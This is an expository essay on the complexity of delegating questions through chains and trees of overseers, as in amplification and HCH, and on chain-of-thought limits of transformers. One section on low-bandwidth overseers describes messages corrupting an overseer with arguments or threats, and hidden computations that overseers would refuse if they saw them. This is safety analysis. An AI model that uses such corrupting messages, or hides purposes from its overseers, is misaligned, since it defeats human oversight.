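L is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Advice is a text of polynomial length that may depend on the question's length but not on its content. The first two rows follow from Barrington's thesis. For the last row, a polynomially long chain of such overseers is a circuit of polynomial size, and a polynomially long message can hold the values of all the circuit's gates.

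Conditions on who writes the rules are called uniformity conditions, and without them the classes include problems that no algorithm can solve. For example, if the right answer depends only on the length of the question, someone could build the answer for each length into the rules, even if no algorithm could find it. Barrington proved that the equivalence with NC¹ also holds under strict uniformity conditions. *Computation with Large Advice* (2023) restates the equivalence without these conditions, using a Turing machine with constant working memory that reads the instructions from an advice tape. The machine reads them in order, so it never has to store its place on the tape.

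Each class in the table contains the one above it, and researchers generally expect all three to be different. Barrington listed the first step as an open problem and pointed out that it can be put in terms of message size. NC¹ equals L, without uniformity conditions, exactly if chains with logarithmically long messages can solve no more than chains with four-bit messages. (The fourth bit is there because each overseer may do so little work.)

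### Low-bandwidth overseers

One reason to want short messages is safety. In amplification, a message might corrupt the overseer who reads it, for example with a misleading philosophical argument or a threat, and that overseer could then pass the corruption on. Christiano proposes letting overseers read only inputs from a small fixed set, so that engineers can check that nothing goes wrong on those inputs. Safety researchers call overseers restricted in this way low-bandwidth overseers. High-bandwidth overseers, by contrast, might read whatever they like for 15 minutes to a day.

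Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ would probably not be. A limit of 10⁸ is tight, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words already makes 10⁸ two-word phrases. With so few inputs, engineers could write down what the person does with each one and use the list instead of the person.

Barrington's overseers fit easily within the limit. Each one needs to see one of five states, one bit of the question and two of the 120 permutations of five states, which makes 5 × 2 × 120² = 144,000 possible inputs. Cai and Furst's overseers don't fit, despite their three-bit messages, because each reads the whole question. An attack in the question would reach all of them.

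Combining the two constructions avoids this. In the version with constant-depth circuits, each overseer's check is a shallow formula, so Barrington's method can replace that overseer with a polynomially long chain. An exponentially long chain can then solve any PSPACE problem, with each overseer reading at most one bit of the question and passing on one of five states. An ordinary program can work out each overseer's rules from only the overseer's position and the question's length.

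A person still couldn't judge these messages. In the table for "*x* and *y*", the third overseer receives state 1 whether both bits are 1 or both are 0, although the right answers differ. In a longer chain the starting state varies as well, so it's even harder to tell from a state how the work is going. An overseer can follow the rule correctly, but it can't notice that the result looks wrong. Mistakes also persist, because permutations keep different states different. If one overseer passes on the wrong state and everyone after it follows the rules, the final state is wrong too.

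Like Hubinger's proofs, the theorems don't show how to split up a question about public transit. When people consider such a question as a whole, they rely on a lot of knowledge that they can't put into words. Low-bandwidth overseers never see the whole question, so someone would first have to turn that knowledge into explicit rules, which may be harder than answering the question.

Short messages also limit only what can happen to a single overseer. Five states are enough for the chain to carry out any PSPACE computation, including one the overseers would refuse to help with if they knew its purpose. Engineers who want to rule that out have to inspect the rules, because it won't show up in any of the messages.

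## What does branching add?

Letting each overseer ask a second question expands the class of problems the delegation can solve from P to PSPACE at polynomial depth, and from PSPACE to EXP at exponential depth. The limits on messages and procedures are the same as for chains.

### Polynomial depth: reaching PSPACE

The standard PSPACE problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, suits a tree well. If the formula starts with "there is an *x*", the overseer asks whether the rest is true with *x* = 0 and whether it is true with *x* = 1, and needs at least one answer to be "true". If it starts with "for all *x*", the overseer asks the same two questions but needs both answers to be "true". Once every variable has a value, an overseer can work out the answer alone. Each level removes one variable, so a formula with *n* variables needs a tree of depth *n*.

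The formula "there is an *x* such that for all *y* there is a *z* with (*x* or *y*) and (not *y* or *z*)" has a tree with one overseer for *x*, two for *y*, four for *z*, and eight leaves. Each row below shows one of the four overseers for *z*, with the answers from its two leaves.

| *x* | *y* | Leaf with *z* = 0 | Leaf with *z* = 1 | Is there a *z*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | false | false |
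| 0 | 1 | false | true | true |
| 1 | 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | 1 | false | true | true |

If *x* and *y* are both 0, "*x* or *y*" is false and *z* makes no difference. If *y* is 1, "not *y* or *z*" is true only if *z* is 1. The overseer for *y* with *x* = 0 receives "false" and "true" from the first two rows and answers "false", because *y* = 0 is a counterexample. The other overseer for *y* receives "true" twice and answers "true". The overseer at the top needs only one "true", so the formula is true. (In a debate about the same formula, the debaters would visit only one of the eight leaves.)

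The overseers could have written all of these questions in advance, so parallel queries are enough for PSPACE.

### Polynomial depth: no more than PSPACE

An algorithm can run a tree's overseers one at a time and store only one path through the tree. It runs the top overseer until a question comes up, then pauses that overseer and runs the one below. When a reply arrives, the algorithm keeps the reply, erases the rest of the finished subtree and resumes the paused overseer. It holds at most one overseer per level, each with at most *p*(*n*) symbols of scratch work, so a tree of depth *d* needs about (*d*+1) · *p*(*n*) memory. This is polynomial, so the tree can solve only problems in PSPACE.

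The same walk works for adaptive questions, because the algorithm has the first reply before it resumes the overseer. It also works if each overseer asks a hundred questions, so asking more than two doesn't enlarge the class. Depth matters more, because a tree with two questions per overseer has only polynomially many overseers if its depth grows like the logarithm of *n*. The algorithm then finishes in polynomial time, so such trees solve only problems in P.

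Complexity theorists usually study these trees as alternating machines, which Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer analysed in 1981. An alternating machine can split into two copies at any step. In some states it accepts if at least one copy accepts, and in others only if both do. These machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE when limited to polynomial time, and exactly those in EXP when limited to polynomial memory but given unlimited time.

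An alternating machine combines the verdicts of its copies only with "or" and "and", whereas an overseer can run any polynomial-time computation on two replies. This extra freedom doesn't change the class either, because the machine can guess both replies bit by bit with "or" splits, compute what the overseer would do with them, and use an "and" split to check that both guesses are right.

### Turning a long chain into a shallow tree

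Exponentially deep chains also solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and one can convert such a chain directly into a tree. Passing answers back up the chain doesn't let it solve any more problems, so the tree only has to find the last message passed down.

Suppose the chain has 2ᵖ links. An overseer who has to find the message 2ᵏ links below message *C* first asks for the message halfway there. If the reply is *M*, the overseer then asks for the message the same number of links below *M*. When only one link is left, the overseer works out the next message alone. The tree has depth *p*.

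For *p* = 50, the chain has about 10¹⁵ levels and the tree has 51. An idealized run of amplification would take one round per level. The tree doesn't reduce the total work, since it has one leaf for every link of the chain. The overseers also can't work on both halves at once, because the second question contains the answer to the first.

Walter Savitch introduced the midpoint argument in 1970 for machines that can choose between several next steps. Such a machine has no single halfway message, so Savitch asked whether it *can* get from *C* to *D* within 2ᵏ steps. It can if, for some midpoint *M*, it can get from *C* to *M* and from *M* to *D* within half that many steps each.

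An overseer with two questions can't try every *M*, but can ask whether any suitable *M* starts with 0 and whether any starts with 1. Fixing all *s* bits of *M* this way takes *s* levels, and overseers at one more level ask about the two halves of the path. The depth is *p* · (*s*+1), or 2,550 if *p* and *s* are both 50. The overseers can now write every question in advance, but the tree has 2²⁵⁵⁰ leaves instead of 2⁵⁰.

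Walking this tree depth first still takes only polynomial memory. It follows that a machine with polynomial memory that is allowed to guess can solve only problems in PSPACE, which is Savitch's theorem for polynomial memory.

### Exponential depth: reaching EXP

An EXP computation may fill an exponentially long tape, which doesn't fit into a message. Hubinger's first proof put the whole tape into every question and therefore stopped at PSPACE. In the second proof, the overseers ask about one cell at a time. Apart from the original question, they use two kinds:

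- **Head question:** What is the machine's state after step *i*, and which symbol is under its head?
- **Cell question:** Which symbol is *j* cells to the right of the head after step *i*? (A negative *j* means to the left.)

The overseer answers a head question about step *i* by asking the head question about step *i*−1 and cell questions about the two cells next to the head. The state and symbol at step *i*−1 determine what the machine writes and where it moves, and the neighbouring symbols show which symbol is under the head after the move.

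To answer a cell question about step *i*, the overseer asks the head question about step *i*−1, works out which way the head moved, and asks about the same cell, counted from the head's old position. If the machine has just written in that cell, the overseer already knows the symbol. An overseer can answer questions about step 0 from the input alone. The overseer with the original question asks the head question about a step by which the machine must have halted.

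Each question contains the original problem and at most two numbers. In an exponentially long run these numbers have polynomially many digits, so the messages stay short. (A head question leads to three further questions, but overseers limited to two can manage this with an extra level.)

No overseer stores the tape, so the overseers work out the same cells again and again. This repetition can give the tree more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves for a run of only 1,000 steps, even though there are only about two million different questions.

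### Exponential depth: no more than EXP

The small number of different questions also gives a matching upper bound. Suppose every message has at most *m* bits, so there are fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ possible questions. An algorithm writes level 0's answer to each question in a table. It then works out level 1's answers, looking up level 0's replies in that table, and continues up the levels in the same way. It keeps only the latest finished table and the one it is filling in. Each table takes exponential time and there are at most exponentially many levels, so the total time is exponential and the problem is in EXP.

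Idealized amplification also adds only one level per round of training, so Hubinger's strategy would need about 2ⁿ rounds to handle a computation of 2ⁿ steps. The EXP result applies to HCH itself, which no feasible number of rounds comes close to reaching.

Trees, unlike chains, gain from even more depth. If the depth is doubly exponential, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the level can replace the step number *i*. Each overseer then asks the level below only what is in a numbered cell and its two neighbours, and the overseers at level 0 read the starting tape. The tree can therefore simulate any machine with an exponentially long tape for as long as it runs. The tables still need only exponential memory, so these trees solve exactly the problems in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

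### The four cases

| | Polynomial depth | Exponential depth |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain** | P | PSPACE |
| **Tree** | PSPACE | EXP |

All four entries are exact, but it is not known whether neighbouring entries differ. Mathematicians have proved only that P and EXP differ. That proof goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in the 1960s, and *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) adapts it to a more general kind of machine.

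The following problem takes exponential time: given a program's code, padded with blanks to length *n*, run the program on that padded code for 2ⁿ steps and give the opposite of its answer. Suppose some program *D* could solve this in polynomial time. Given its own code with enough padding, *D* would finish within 2ⁿ steps. The right answer would then be the opposite of *D*'s answer, so *D* would be wrong.

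Since P and EXP differ, PSPACE can't equal both. Branching therefore enlarges the class of solvable problems at polynomial depth, exponential depth, or both, but nobody has proved which. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomially deep tree could solve only what a single overseer can, and branching would matter only at exponential depth. If PSPACE equalled EXP, branching would matter only at polynomial depth.

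### How much memory does a tree need?

An engineer who runs a tree one overseer at a time has to store each reply until the overseer above can use it. If each overseer asks two questions, storing one reply per level is always enough, but many trees need fewer. When an overseer has written both questions in advance, the engineer can start with the one that needs more storage, then keep only its reply while working on the other.

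The number of replies to keep is the tree's Strahler number. Ganardi and Lohrey, in *On the Complexity of Computing Strahler Numbers*, define it from the bottom up. A leaf has number 0. An overseer gets the larger of its two subtrees' numbers or, if the two are equal, that number plus one. Andrey Ershov showed that this is also the smallest number of registers a computer needs to evaluate an arithmetic expression.

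The tree for the formula with eight leaves has Strahler number 3. If every overseer in a tree asks two questions, one of them to somebody who answers alone, the tree has Strahler number 1, however deep it is. A tree's Strahler number is at most the base-2 logarithm of its number of leaves.

Strahler numbers also explain why two of the four cases are PSPACE. A chain has Strahler number 0, because an overseer that asks only one question has the same number as the overseer below it. A tree's number is at most its depth. The following argument shows that any tree with a polynomial Strahler number stays within PSPACE, even if it is exponentially deep.

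A machine that may guess can evaluate such a tree from the bottom. It starts with a question at level 0, works out the reply, guesses which question one level up led to it, and runs that overseer to check. If the overseer also asks another question, the machine sets aside its current question and reply, works out the missing reply in the same way, and continues upwards. It can choose its route so that the missing reply always comes from a subtree with a smaller Strahler number. It then never has more items set aside than the Strahler number of the whole tree. A wrong guess ends the attempt without an answer, so it can't produce a wrong one, and Savitch's theorem removes the need to guess.

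So great depth alone doesn't take a tree beyond PSPACE. Unless PSPACE equals EXP, Hubinger's trees must have Strahler numbers that grow faster than any polynomial.

### Using memory that is already full

The engineer can also save memory by using the same space for two purposes. *Tree evaluation* means computing the value at the top of a tree in which each leaf holds *b* bits and each other node applies a given function to the values of its *d* children. Williams (2025) notes in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that the obvious depth-first method needs memory proportional to *d* · *b* · *h* for a tree of height *h*. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz reduced this to *d* · *b* + *h* · log(*d* · *b*). With two children per node, 10,000 bits per value and a height of 1,000, this cuts the memory needed from 20 million bits to about 34,000, ignoring constant factors.

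Their method computes with memory that still holds other data and restores the data afterwards. In a comment on Aaronson (2025), in *Ryan Williams strikes again*, Mertz explained that it relies on recovering a polynomial's value at one point from its values at several others, each shifted by a multiple of the old data. A simpler identity shows the idea. Suppose two registers hold numbers *a* and *b* that the engineer still needs, and the task is to multiply *u* by *v*:

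(*a*+*u*)(*b*+*v*) − *a*(*b*+*v*) − (*a*+*u*)*b* + *ab* = *uv*

The engineer adds *u* and *v* to the registers and then subtracts them, while a third register collects the four products. If the registers hold 7 and 4, and *u* and *v* are 3 and 5, the total is 90 − 63 − 40 + 28 = 15, and the registers end up holding 7 and 4 again. Barrington's four overseers computed an AND in much the same way, by applying two permutations and then undoing them.

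The engineer has to recompute *u* and *v* each time, so using less memory takes more time. For an input of length *n*, Cook and Mertz's algorithm uses about log *n* · log log *n* memory but takes more than polynomial time. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) presents a polynomial-time version that uses slightly more memory.

### From trees back to ordinary computers

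Williams used tree evaluation to show that any *t*-step computation on a Turing machine with a fixed number of tapes needs only about √(*t* log *t*) memory. The proof cuts the computation into blocks of *b* steps. Computing a block requires only the stretches of tape it touches, as a few earlier blocks left them. The last block is therefore the root of a tree of height about *t*/*b*, with values of about *b* bits each.

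Depth-first evaluation would take *b* · *t*/*b* = *t* bits, which saves nothing. Cook and Mertz's method takes about *b* + (*t*/*b*) · log *b* bits, which is smallest when *b* is about √(*t* log *t*). For a trillion steps, that is roughly six million bits, ignoring constant factors. The best earlier result, from the 1970s, was *t*/log *t*, or about 25 billion bits.

Williams recalled in the comments on Aaronson's post that he held the result back for months, convinced that either the reduction or Cook and Mertz's algorithm contained a mistake.

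All these methods save memory by computing the same thing more than once, and they need the same result each time. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, points out that a machine that tosses coins would need the same coin tosses at every repetition. He proves a much weaker bound for such machines, *t*/√(log *t*). Human overseers raise the same problem, because a person asked a question twice may answer it differently.

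### Will anyone separate P from PSPACE?

Williams's theorem also implies that some problems solvable with *n* bits of memory take nearly *n*² steps. Machines with more memory can solve more problems, so some problem can be solved with *n* bits but not with much less. If an algorithm solved it in much less than *n*² steps, then by the theorem it could also be solved with much less than *n* bits, which is a contradiction. Earlier lower bounds for general multitape machines were only about *n* log *n*. *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) reports that Wehar has since used the theorem to prove a nearly quadratic bound for a natural problem, deciding whether there is a string that every automaton in a list accepts.

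To separate P from PSPACE, the exponent 2 would have to become arbitrarily large. Simulating *t* steps with about *t*^ε memory for every ε above 0 would be enough. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that an OpenAI model produced, includes a simulation that uses about *t*^(2/5) memory, but only for machines with one tape.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have settled whether P equals PSPACE or whether PSPACE equals EXP. A proof that P ≠ NP would also show that P ≠ PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) wrote afterwards in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far".

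Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, disagrees. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says he expects never to see a proof, "by man or machine". An earlier post on Computational Complexity explains that the algebraic proof offers no technique for handling everything an ordinary algorithm can do.

Most complexity theorists expect P, PSPACE and EXP all to be different, but such expectations can be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how slow satisfiability algorithms must be. The new algorithm is still far from polynomial, so it doesn't suggest that P equals NP, let alone that P equals PSPACE. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave open whether PSPACE equals EXP, and so whether branching adds anything at exponential depth.

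## Which tasks does branching speed up, and which stay sequential?

Branching speeds up tasks whose parts overseers can work on separately, such as adding a long list of numbers. Complexity theorists believe that other tasks, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, need a long sequence of steps no matter how the overseers are arranged. Nobody has proved this.

All of these tasks are in P, so one overseer that can take polynomial time can do any of them alone, and the differences between them disappear. Arranging such overseers in a chain of polynomial depth, or in a tree of logarithmic depth with two questions per overseer, doesn't let them solve problems outside P. The choice between a chain and a tree starts to matter when each overseer does very little, such as adding two numbers or combining two bits.

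### Waiting time and labour

The usual model for this kind of work is a Boolean circuit, which is made of gates that each compute the "and" or "or" of two bits or the "not" of one. The bits come from the input or from earlier gates, and a gate can send its output to any number of later gates. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any route from the input to the output. If each gate is an overseer who needs one minute, the size is the total labour in minutes, and the depth is the number of minutes until the answer is ready, provided there are always enough overseers.

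A problem is in NCᵏ if polynomial-size circuits can solve it with depth at most a constant times (log *n*)ᵏ. A simple procedure must also be able to write out the circuit for each input length. NC is the union of the classes NCᵏ over all *k*. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) describes it as the class of problems with efficient parallel algorithms. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so for a million-bit input, (log *n*)² is only about 400.

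In a circuit, two gates can read the same earlier gate, whereas in a delegation tree each overseer who needs an answer has to ask for it afresh. A circuit with 50 layers of two gates, in which every gate reads both gates of the layer below, has 100 gates. The corresponding tree has one overseer for the output and twice as many in each layer below, so the bottom layer has 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, each computing one of the same two bits. In general, a tree of depth *d* may repeat a piece of work up to 2ᵈ times.

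A chain can carry results forward instead. In this example, 50 overseers are enough if each computes one layer and passes on its two bits. The same method works for any circuit, as long as each message can hold all the values later overseers will need.

Overseers in a tree can also avoid the repetition by keeping a shared list of answered questions. In amplification, the trained model serves this purpose.

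### Adding 1,024 numbers

A chain of overseers can add 1,024 numbers by having each one add the next number to a running total, which takes 1,023 steps. In a tree, 512 overseers each add a pair of numbers, then 256 overseers each add a pair of the results, and so on until one number is left after 10 rounds. Both methods use 1,023 additions, but at one minute per addition, the chain takes about 17 hours and the tree takes 10 minutes.

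The tree needs all 512 overseers only for the first minute. With 32 overseers, a sixteenth as many, each can add up 32 of the numbers in 31 minutes, and combining their totals takes 5 more minutes. The total of 36 minutes is still far closer to the tree's time than to the chain's.

Addition suits a tree because grouping the numbers differently doesn't change the total. The same is true of multiplication, which is Limaye and Husfeldt's example, and of finding the largest number in a list.

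### Finding a path

Suppose 1,024 towns are joined by one-way roads, and someone wants to know whether a route exists from one town to another. The ordinary method starts in the first town and follows each road once, marking the towns it reaches. There may be about a million roads, so the search may take about a million steps.

The parallel method first fills in a table showing, for every pair of towns, whether one can get from the first to the second using at most one road. The next table covers routes of up to two roads. Its entry for *u* to *v* is "yes" if, for some town *w*, the first table has a "yes" for both *u* to *w* and *w* to *v*. The third table covers up to four roads, and after 10 doublings the table covers up to 1,024. No route needs more than 1,023 roads, because it never has to visit a town twice. This is the midpoint argument behind Savitch's theorem, except that the overseers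 keep all their answers.

For each pair, one layer of gates checks the 1,024 possible midpoints, and 10 more layers combine the results with "or". Ten doublings therefore take 110 layers. This reduces the wait from a million steps to 110, but the circuit has about 21 billion gates, so it needs roughly 20,000 times the labour. If the overseers didn't share answers, the tree would have 2¹¹⁰ leaves, or about 10³³.

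The depth grows like (log *n*)² and the size stays polynomial, so finding a path is in NC².

Doubling can also shorten some chains. In Barrington's proof that five-state chains solve only problems in NC¹, a circuit combines the rules of neighbouring overseers in pairs. If messages have about log *n* bits, a table of what an overseer would pass on for each message it might receive still has only polynomially many entries, and the whole problem is in NC². But if messages have 100 bits, each table needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Whether doubling works therefore depends much more on the length of the messages than on the length of the chain.

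### Evaluating a circuit

The third task is to compute a circuit's output from a description of its gates and the value of each input bit. The obvious method orders the gates so that each comes after the gates whose outputs it uses, then evaluates them one at a time. A chain can do this by passing on the values computed so far. Separate overseers could also evaluate all the gates in a layer at the same time, but a circuit can have as many layers as gates. A circuit with a million gates in a single line would still take a million rounds this way.

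In 1975, Richard Ladner proved that the circuit value problem is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a procedure that is easy to run in parallel. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too.

We can translate any polynomial-time problem into circuit evaluation by laying out the run of a Turing machine that solves it as a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each tape cell. A cell's contents after a step (including whether the head is there, and in which state) depend only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step. Copies of the same small group of gates can therefore compute every entry of the grid, and the resulting circuit outputs the machine's answer. Because the pattern repeats, many overseers can write out the circuit at once.

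### Ruzzo's trees

Around 1980, Walter Ruzzo proved that trees with very short messages and depth proportional to (log *n*)ᵏ solve exactly the problems in NCᵏ. (For *k* = 1, this requires a strict rule about how the circuits are generated.) In these trees, each overseer combines two replies with "and" or "or", as in an alternating machine. A question has only about log *n* bits, enough to name a place in the original input, and an overseer at the bottom can look up the bit there. A 1981 theorem of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer shows that trees of this kind with polynomial depth solve everything in P.

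There are only polynomially many questions of this length, so a circuit can do the same work with polynomially many gates, even when the tree is much larger.

A proof of "yes" is a smaller tree that keeps one true branch at each "or", since one is enough, and both branches at each "and". Ruzzo also proved that if every "yes" has a proof of polynomial size, the trees solve exactly the problems in the class LOGCFL, which includes parsing a sentence with a context-free grammar. All of these problems are in NC², even if the proofs are polynomially deep.

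Suppose a proof involves 1,000 overseers but is so lopsided that it is nearly 500 levels deep. Some overseer is at the top of a part containing between a third and two thirds of the proof. An "or" can guess the question this overseer received, and an "and" can then separately check that the answer is "yes" and that the rest of the proof works given that answer. Each part has at most about two thirds of the original size, so roughly 17 rounds of cutting are enough. Ruzzo adds further cuts so that no question has to list many assumed answers. Guessing a question bit by bit takes about log *n* levels in each round, so the total depth is about (log *n*)².

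Splitting a question unevenly is therefore not much of an obstacle if the whole proof is small. This theorem doesn't apply to circuit evaluation, because a proof may have to repeat the same subquestions exponentially many times.

### An algorithm can look sequential when the problem isn't

Suppose *n* workers can each do some of *n* jobs, and a manager wants to know whether everyone can have a different job. Complexity theorists call this problem bipartite perfect matching. The classical algorithms start with a partial assignment, look for a series of swaps that gives one more worker a job, and repeat. Each series depends on all the earlier ones, and the best known parallel version of this approach still takes about *n*^(2/3) rounds.

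László Lovász found a different method in 1979. The manager makes a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, and writes a random number wherever the worker can do the job and 0 elsewhere. The determinant of this table is a sum with one term for each way of giving everyone a job. It is 0 if there is no such way, and very likely nonzero otherwise, because the random numbers make the terms unlikely to cancel. Computing a determinant is in NC².

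*Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, June 2026) removed the need for random numbers. The method adds some columns to the table and replaces each nonzero entry with a fixed matrix from the theory of error-correcting codes. The paper proves that the rows of the resulting large matrix are linearly independent exactly if everyone can have a job. For three workers, each inserted matrix already has 75 rows and 28 columns. The paper also gives an NC algorithm that finds the assignment.

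So if every known algorithm for a task proceeds step by step, that is weak evidence that the task must be done that way. NC algorithms also aren't necessarily fast in practice. In a comment on Limaye and Husfeldt's post, the complexity theorist Eric Allender wrote that he didn't think results of this kind lead to faster programs for graphics processors.

### Does NC equal P?

Most researchers believe NC is smaller than P, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have proved or disproved this. Work on matching was never likely to disprove it, because matching isn't known to be P-complete.

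NC is known to be smaller than PSPACE. Evaluating a circuit of polylogarithmic depth one path at a time takes only polylogarithmic memory, and machines with polynomial memory can solve problems that machines with polylogarithmic memory can't. So NC must be smaller than P, or P smaller than PSPACE, or both. Proving that every problem in P can be parallelized would therefore also prove that P differs from PSPACE.

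Several theorems from autumn 2026 concern smaller classes. According to posts on Computational Complexity, OpenAI proved that L = RL = BPL, which means that coin tosses don't help algorithms with logarithmic memory. William Hoza proved that NL = UL. Finding a path is a complete problem for NL, and UL's machines may guess but have at most one successful sequence of guesses for each input. All of these classes are inside NC², so the results don't change what is known about whether NC equals P.

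The proof of VP ≠ VNP is a lower bound for circuits, but it is less relevant than it might seem, because branching always helps the circuits it covers. These circuits add and multiply numbers, and VP contains the polynomials of moderate degree that they can compute with polynomially many gates. One can convert any of these circuits into one of depth O((log *n*)²) that still has polynomial size. The conversion depends on the limit on degree, so it doesn't apply to a chain that computes *x* to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by squaring 1,000 times.

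The Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is the claim that circuits of polynomial size and depth O((log *n*)²) can't count the solutions to NP problems. As Computational Complexity points out, the new theorem doesn't imply this. Counting solutions is at least as hard as any problem in P, so proving that some problem in P has no polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic depth, however the circuits are constructed, would also prove the Boolean counterpart. That stronger form of NC ≠ P therefore also seems out of reach for now.

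### What a language model computes in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work showing that a single pass, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits can solve if each gate can take any number of bits and compute whether most of them are 1.

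TC⁰ is part of NC¹, because a small tree of ordinary gates can compute the same output as a majority gate. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC⁰, but following Barrington's five-state chain is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as researchers expect, no transformer can follow such chains of arbitrary length in a single pass, even though each step only looks up one of five states.

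A transformer can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each pass produces one token that the next pass can read, so the computation gets deeper with every token. To evaluate a circuit, for example, the model can write the value of one gate per token. For each new gate, it only has to find two earlier values and combine them, which takes a fixed number of layers.

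William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that transformers of a fixed size that write polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P and no problems outside P (recounted in Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026, *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*).

### How many written steps does a task need?

Barceló and colleagues prove exact results for a very simple kind of transformer. It has one layer, and each of its attention heads picks out a single earlier token instead of blending several. The input is a table that assigns a number from 1 to *n* to each number from 1 to *n*. The model must look up the entry for 1, then the entry for that result, and so on, for ℓ lookups in total. "What is the birthday of Chopin's father?" has the same form, with two lookups.

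The model can do ℓ table lookups in ℓ written steps, one for each lookup. Barceló and colleagues prove that it needs at least ℓ steps, however many heads it has, if the table is long enough. Finding the position of the *k*th 1 in a string of bits likewise takes exactly *k* steps.

Neither task is sequential in the sense of complexity theory. Overseers can compose a table with itself, then do the same with each result, covering 1,024 lookups in 10 rounds. Counting the 1s in a string is in TC⁰. The lower bounds depend on the model having only one layer, and a deeper model may need far fewer written steps.

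For a model with one head and yes-or-no questions about strings of bits, the number of steps needed equals the rank of the question. Consider a procedure that reads one bit at a time and chooses which bit to read next from the values so far. All its possible runs form a decision tree. The rank of this tree is its Strahler number, which also measures how many replies an engineer must store when running a delegation tree. The rank of the question is the smallest rank of any decision tree that answers it. A procedure can check whether all bits are 1 by reading them in order and stopping at the first 0. Its tree has rank 1, so the model needs only one step for a string of any length. Checking whether the number of 1s in a string of *n* bits is odd requires reading every bit in every case, so the rank is *n* and the model needs *n* steps.

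Longer reasoning isn't always better for a model that learns from examples. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari treat each prediction as a choice between *m* options. The probability of error grows like *m*^(2/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions along which the training data really vary. Splitting one choice between *N* answers into several smaller choices makes each choice less error-prone, but the errors add up across steps. The total error is smallest when every step has about e^(*d*/2) options.

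For example, suppose *d* is 4 and there are a million possible answers. In arbitrary units, the error is 1,000 for a direct answer, about 19 for seven steps with about seven options each, and about 28 for twenty steps with two options each. According to Nadgir and colleagues, reasoning helps only if the task breaks up into simpler steps and similar questions can have very different answers. Models that think longer than necessary can do worse.

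### Do important tasks need sequential computation?

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that for reasoning, planning and predicting physical systems, parallel computation alone won't bring enough progress, so models will also need more steps in sequence. They call a problem inherently serial if it is outside TC, the extension of TC⁰ to circuits of polylogarithmic depth. TC is the same class as NC, so claiming that a problem in P is inherently serial depends on the unproved assumption that NC and P differ.

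One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a table with eight entries gives each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's value many steps later is P-complete. Idealized billiard balls can also carry out any computation, so predicting exactly where they will be is just as hard.

Running more steps in sequence doesn't always let a model solve harder problems. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and cleaning it up over hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if a single step is in TC⁰, any problem such a model can solve with high probability is also in TC⁰, even with infinitely many steps. This is because the model converges so fast that a constant number of steps gets close enough to its final output. The proof assumes that the model is well trained and that the size of the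 output doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

P-completeness concerns only the hardest cases and exact answers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A parallel method may still handle most cases that come up, or give a good enough approximation. P-completeness also doesn't rule out large speedups that fall short of polylogarithmic time. Reducing a million steps to a thousand may be enough in practice, even if reducing them to 400 is impossible.

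Their argument about mathematical questions seems weaker. They compare a school word problem to an arithmetic circuit, since each quantity depends on earlier ones, and evaluating arbitrary arithmetic circuits is P-complete. But a word problem that uses only addition and multiplication rarely multiplies results together often enough to reach a huge degree, so the conversion for VP gives a shallow circuit for the same calculation. They also cite experiments in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several short ones that used as many tokens in total. Each short chain attempts the whole question, so these experiments don't test a tree whose overseers divide the question up.

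## How many questions are needed when the helper knows more than the asker?

If a helper can solve any NP problem, an overseer with *k* adaptive yes-or-no questions can solve exactly the same problems as one with 2ᵏ − 1 parallel questions. For example, an overseer who asks ten questions one after another can solve the same problems as one who asks 1,023 all at once.

So far, each overseer's help came from a weaker level. Now suppose the overseers are still polynomial-time procedures, but a helper below them correctly answers any NP question, such as whether a formula is satisfiable, in one step. P^NP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve with this helper. If the procedure may ask at most *k* questions, the class is P^NP[*k*], a bounded-query class.

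### Solvers as helpers

The model fits an overseer with a reliable specialised program, such as a satisfiability solver. The overseer writes a formula and uses the solver's reply. If the reply is "yes", the overseer can ask further questions to find a satisfying assignment, and then check it.

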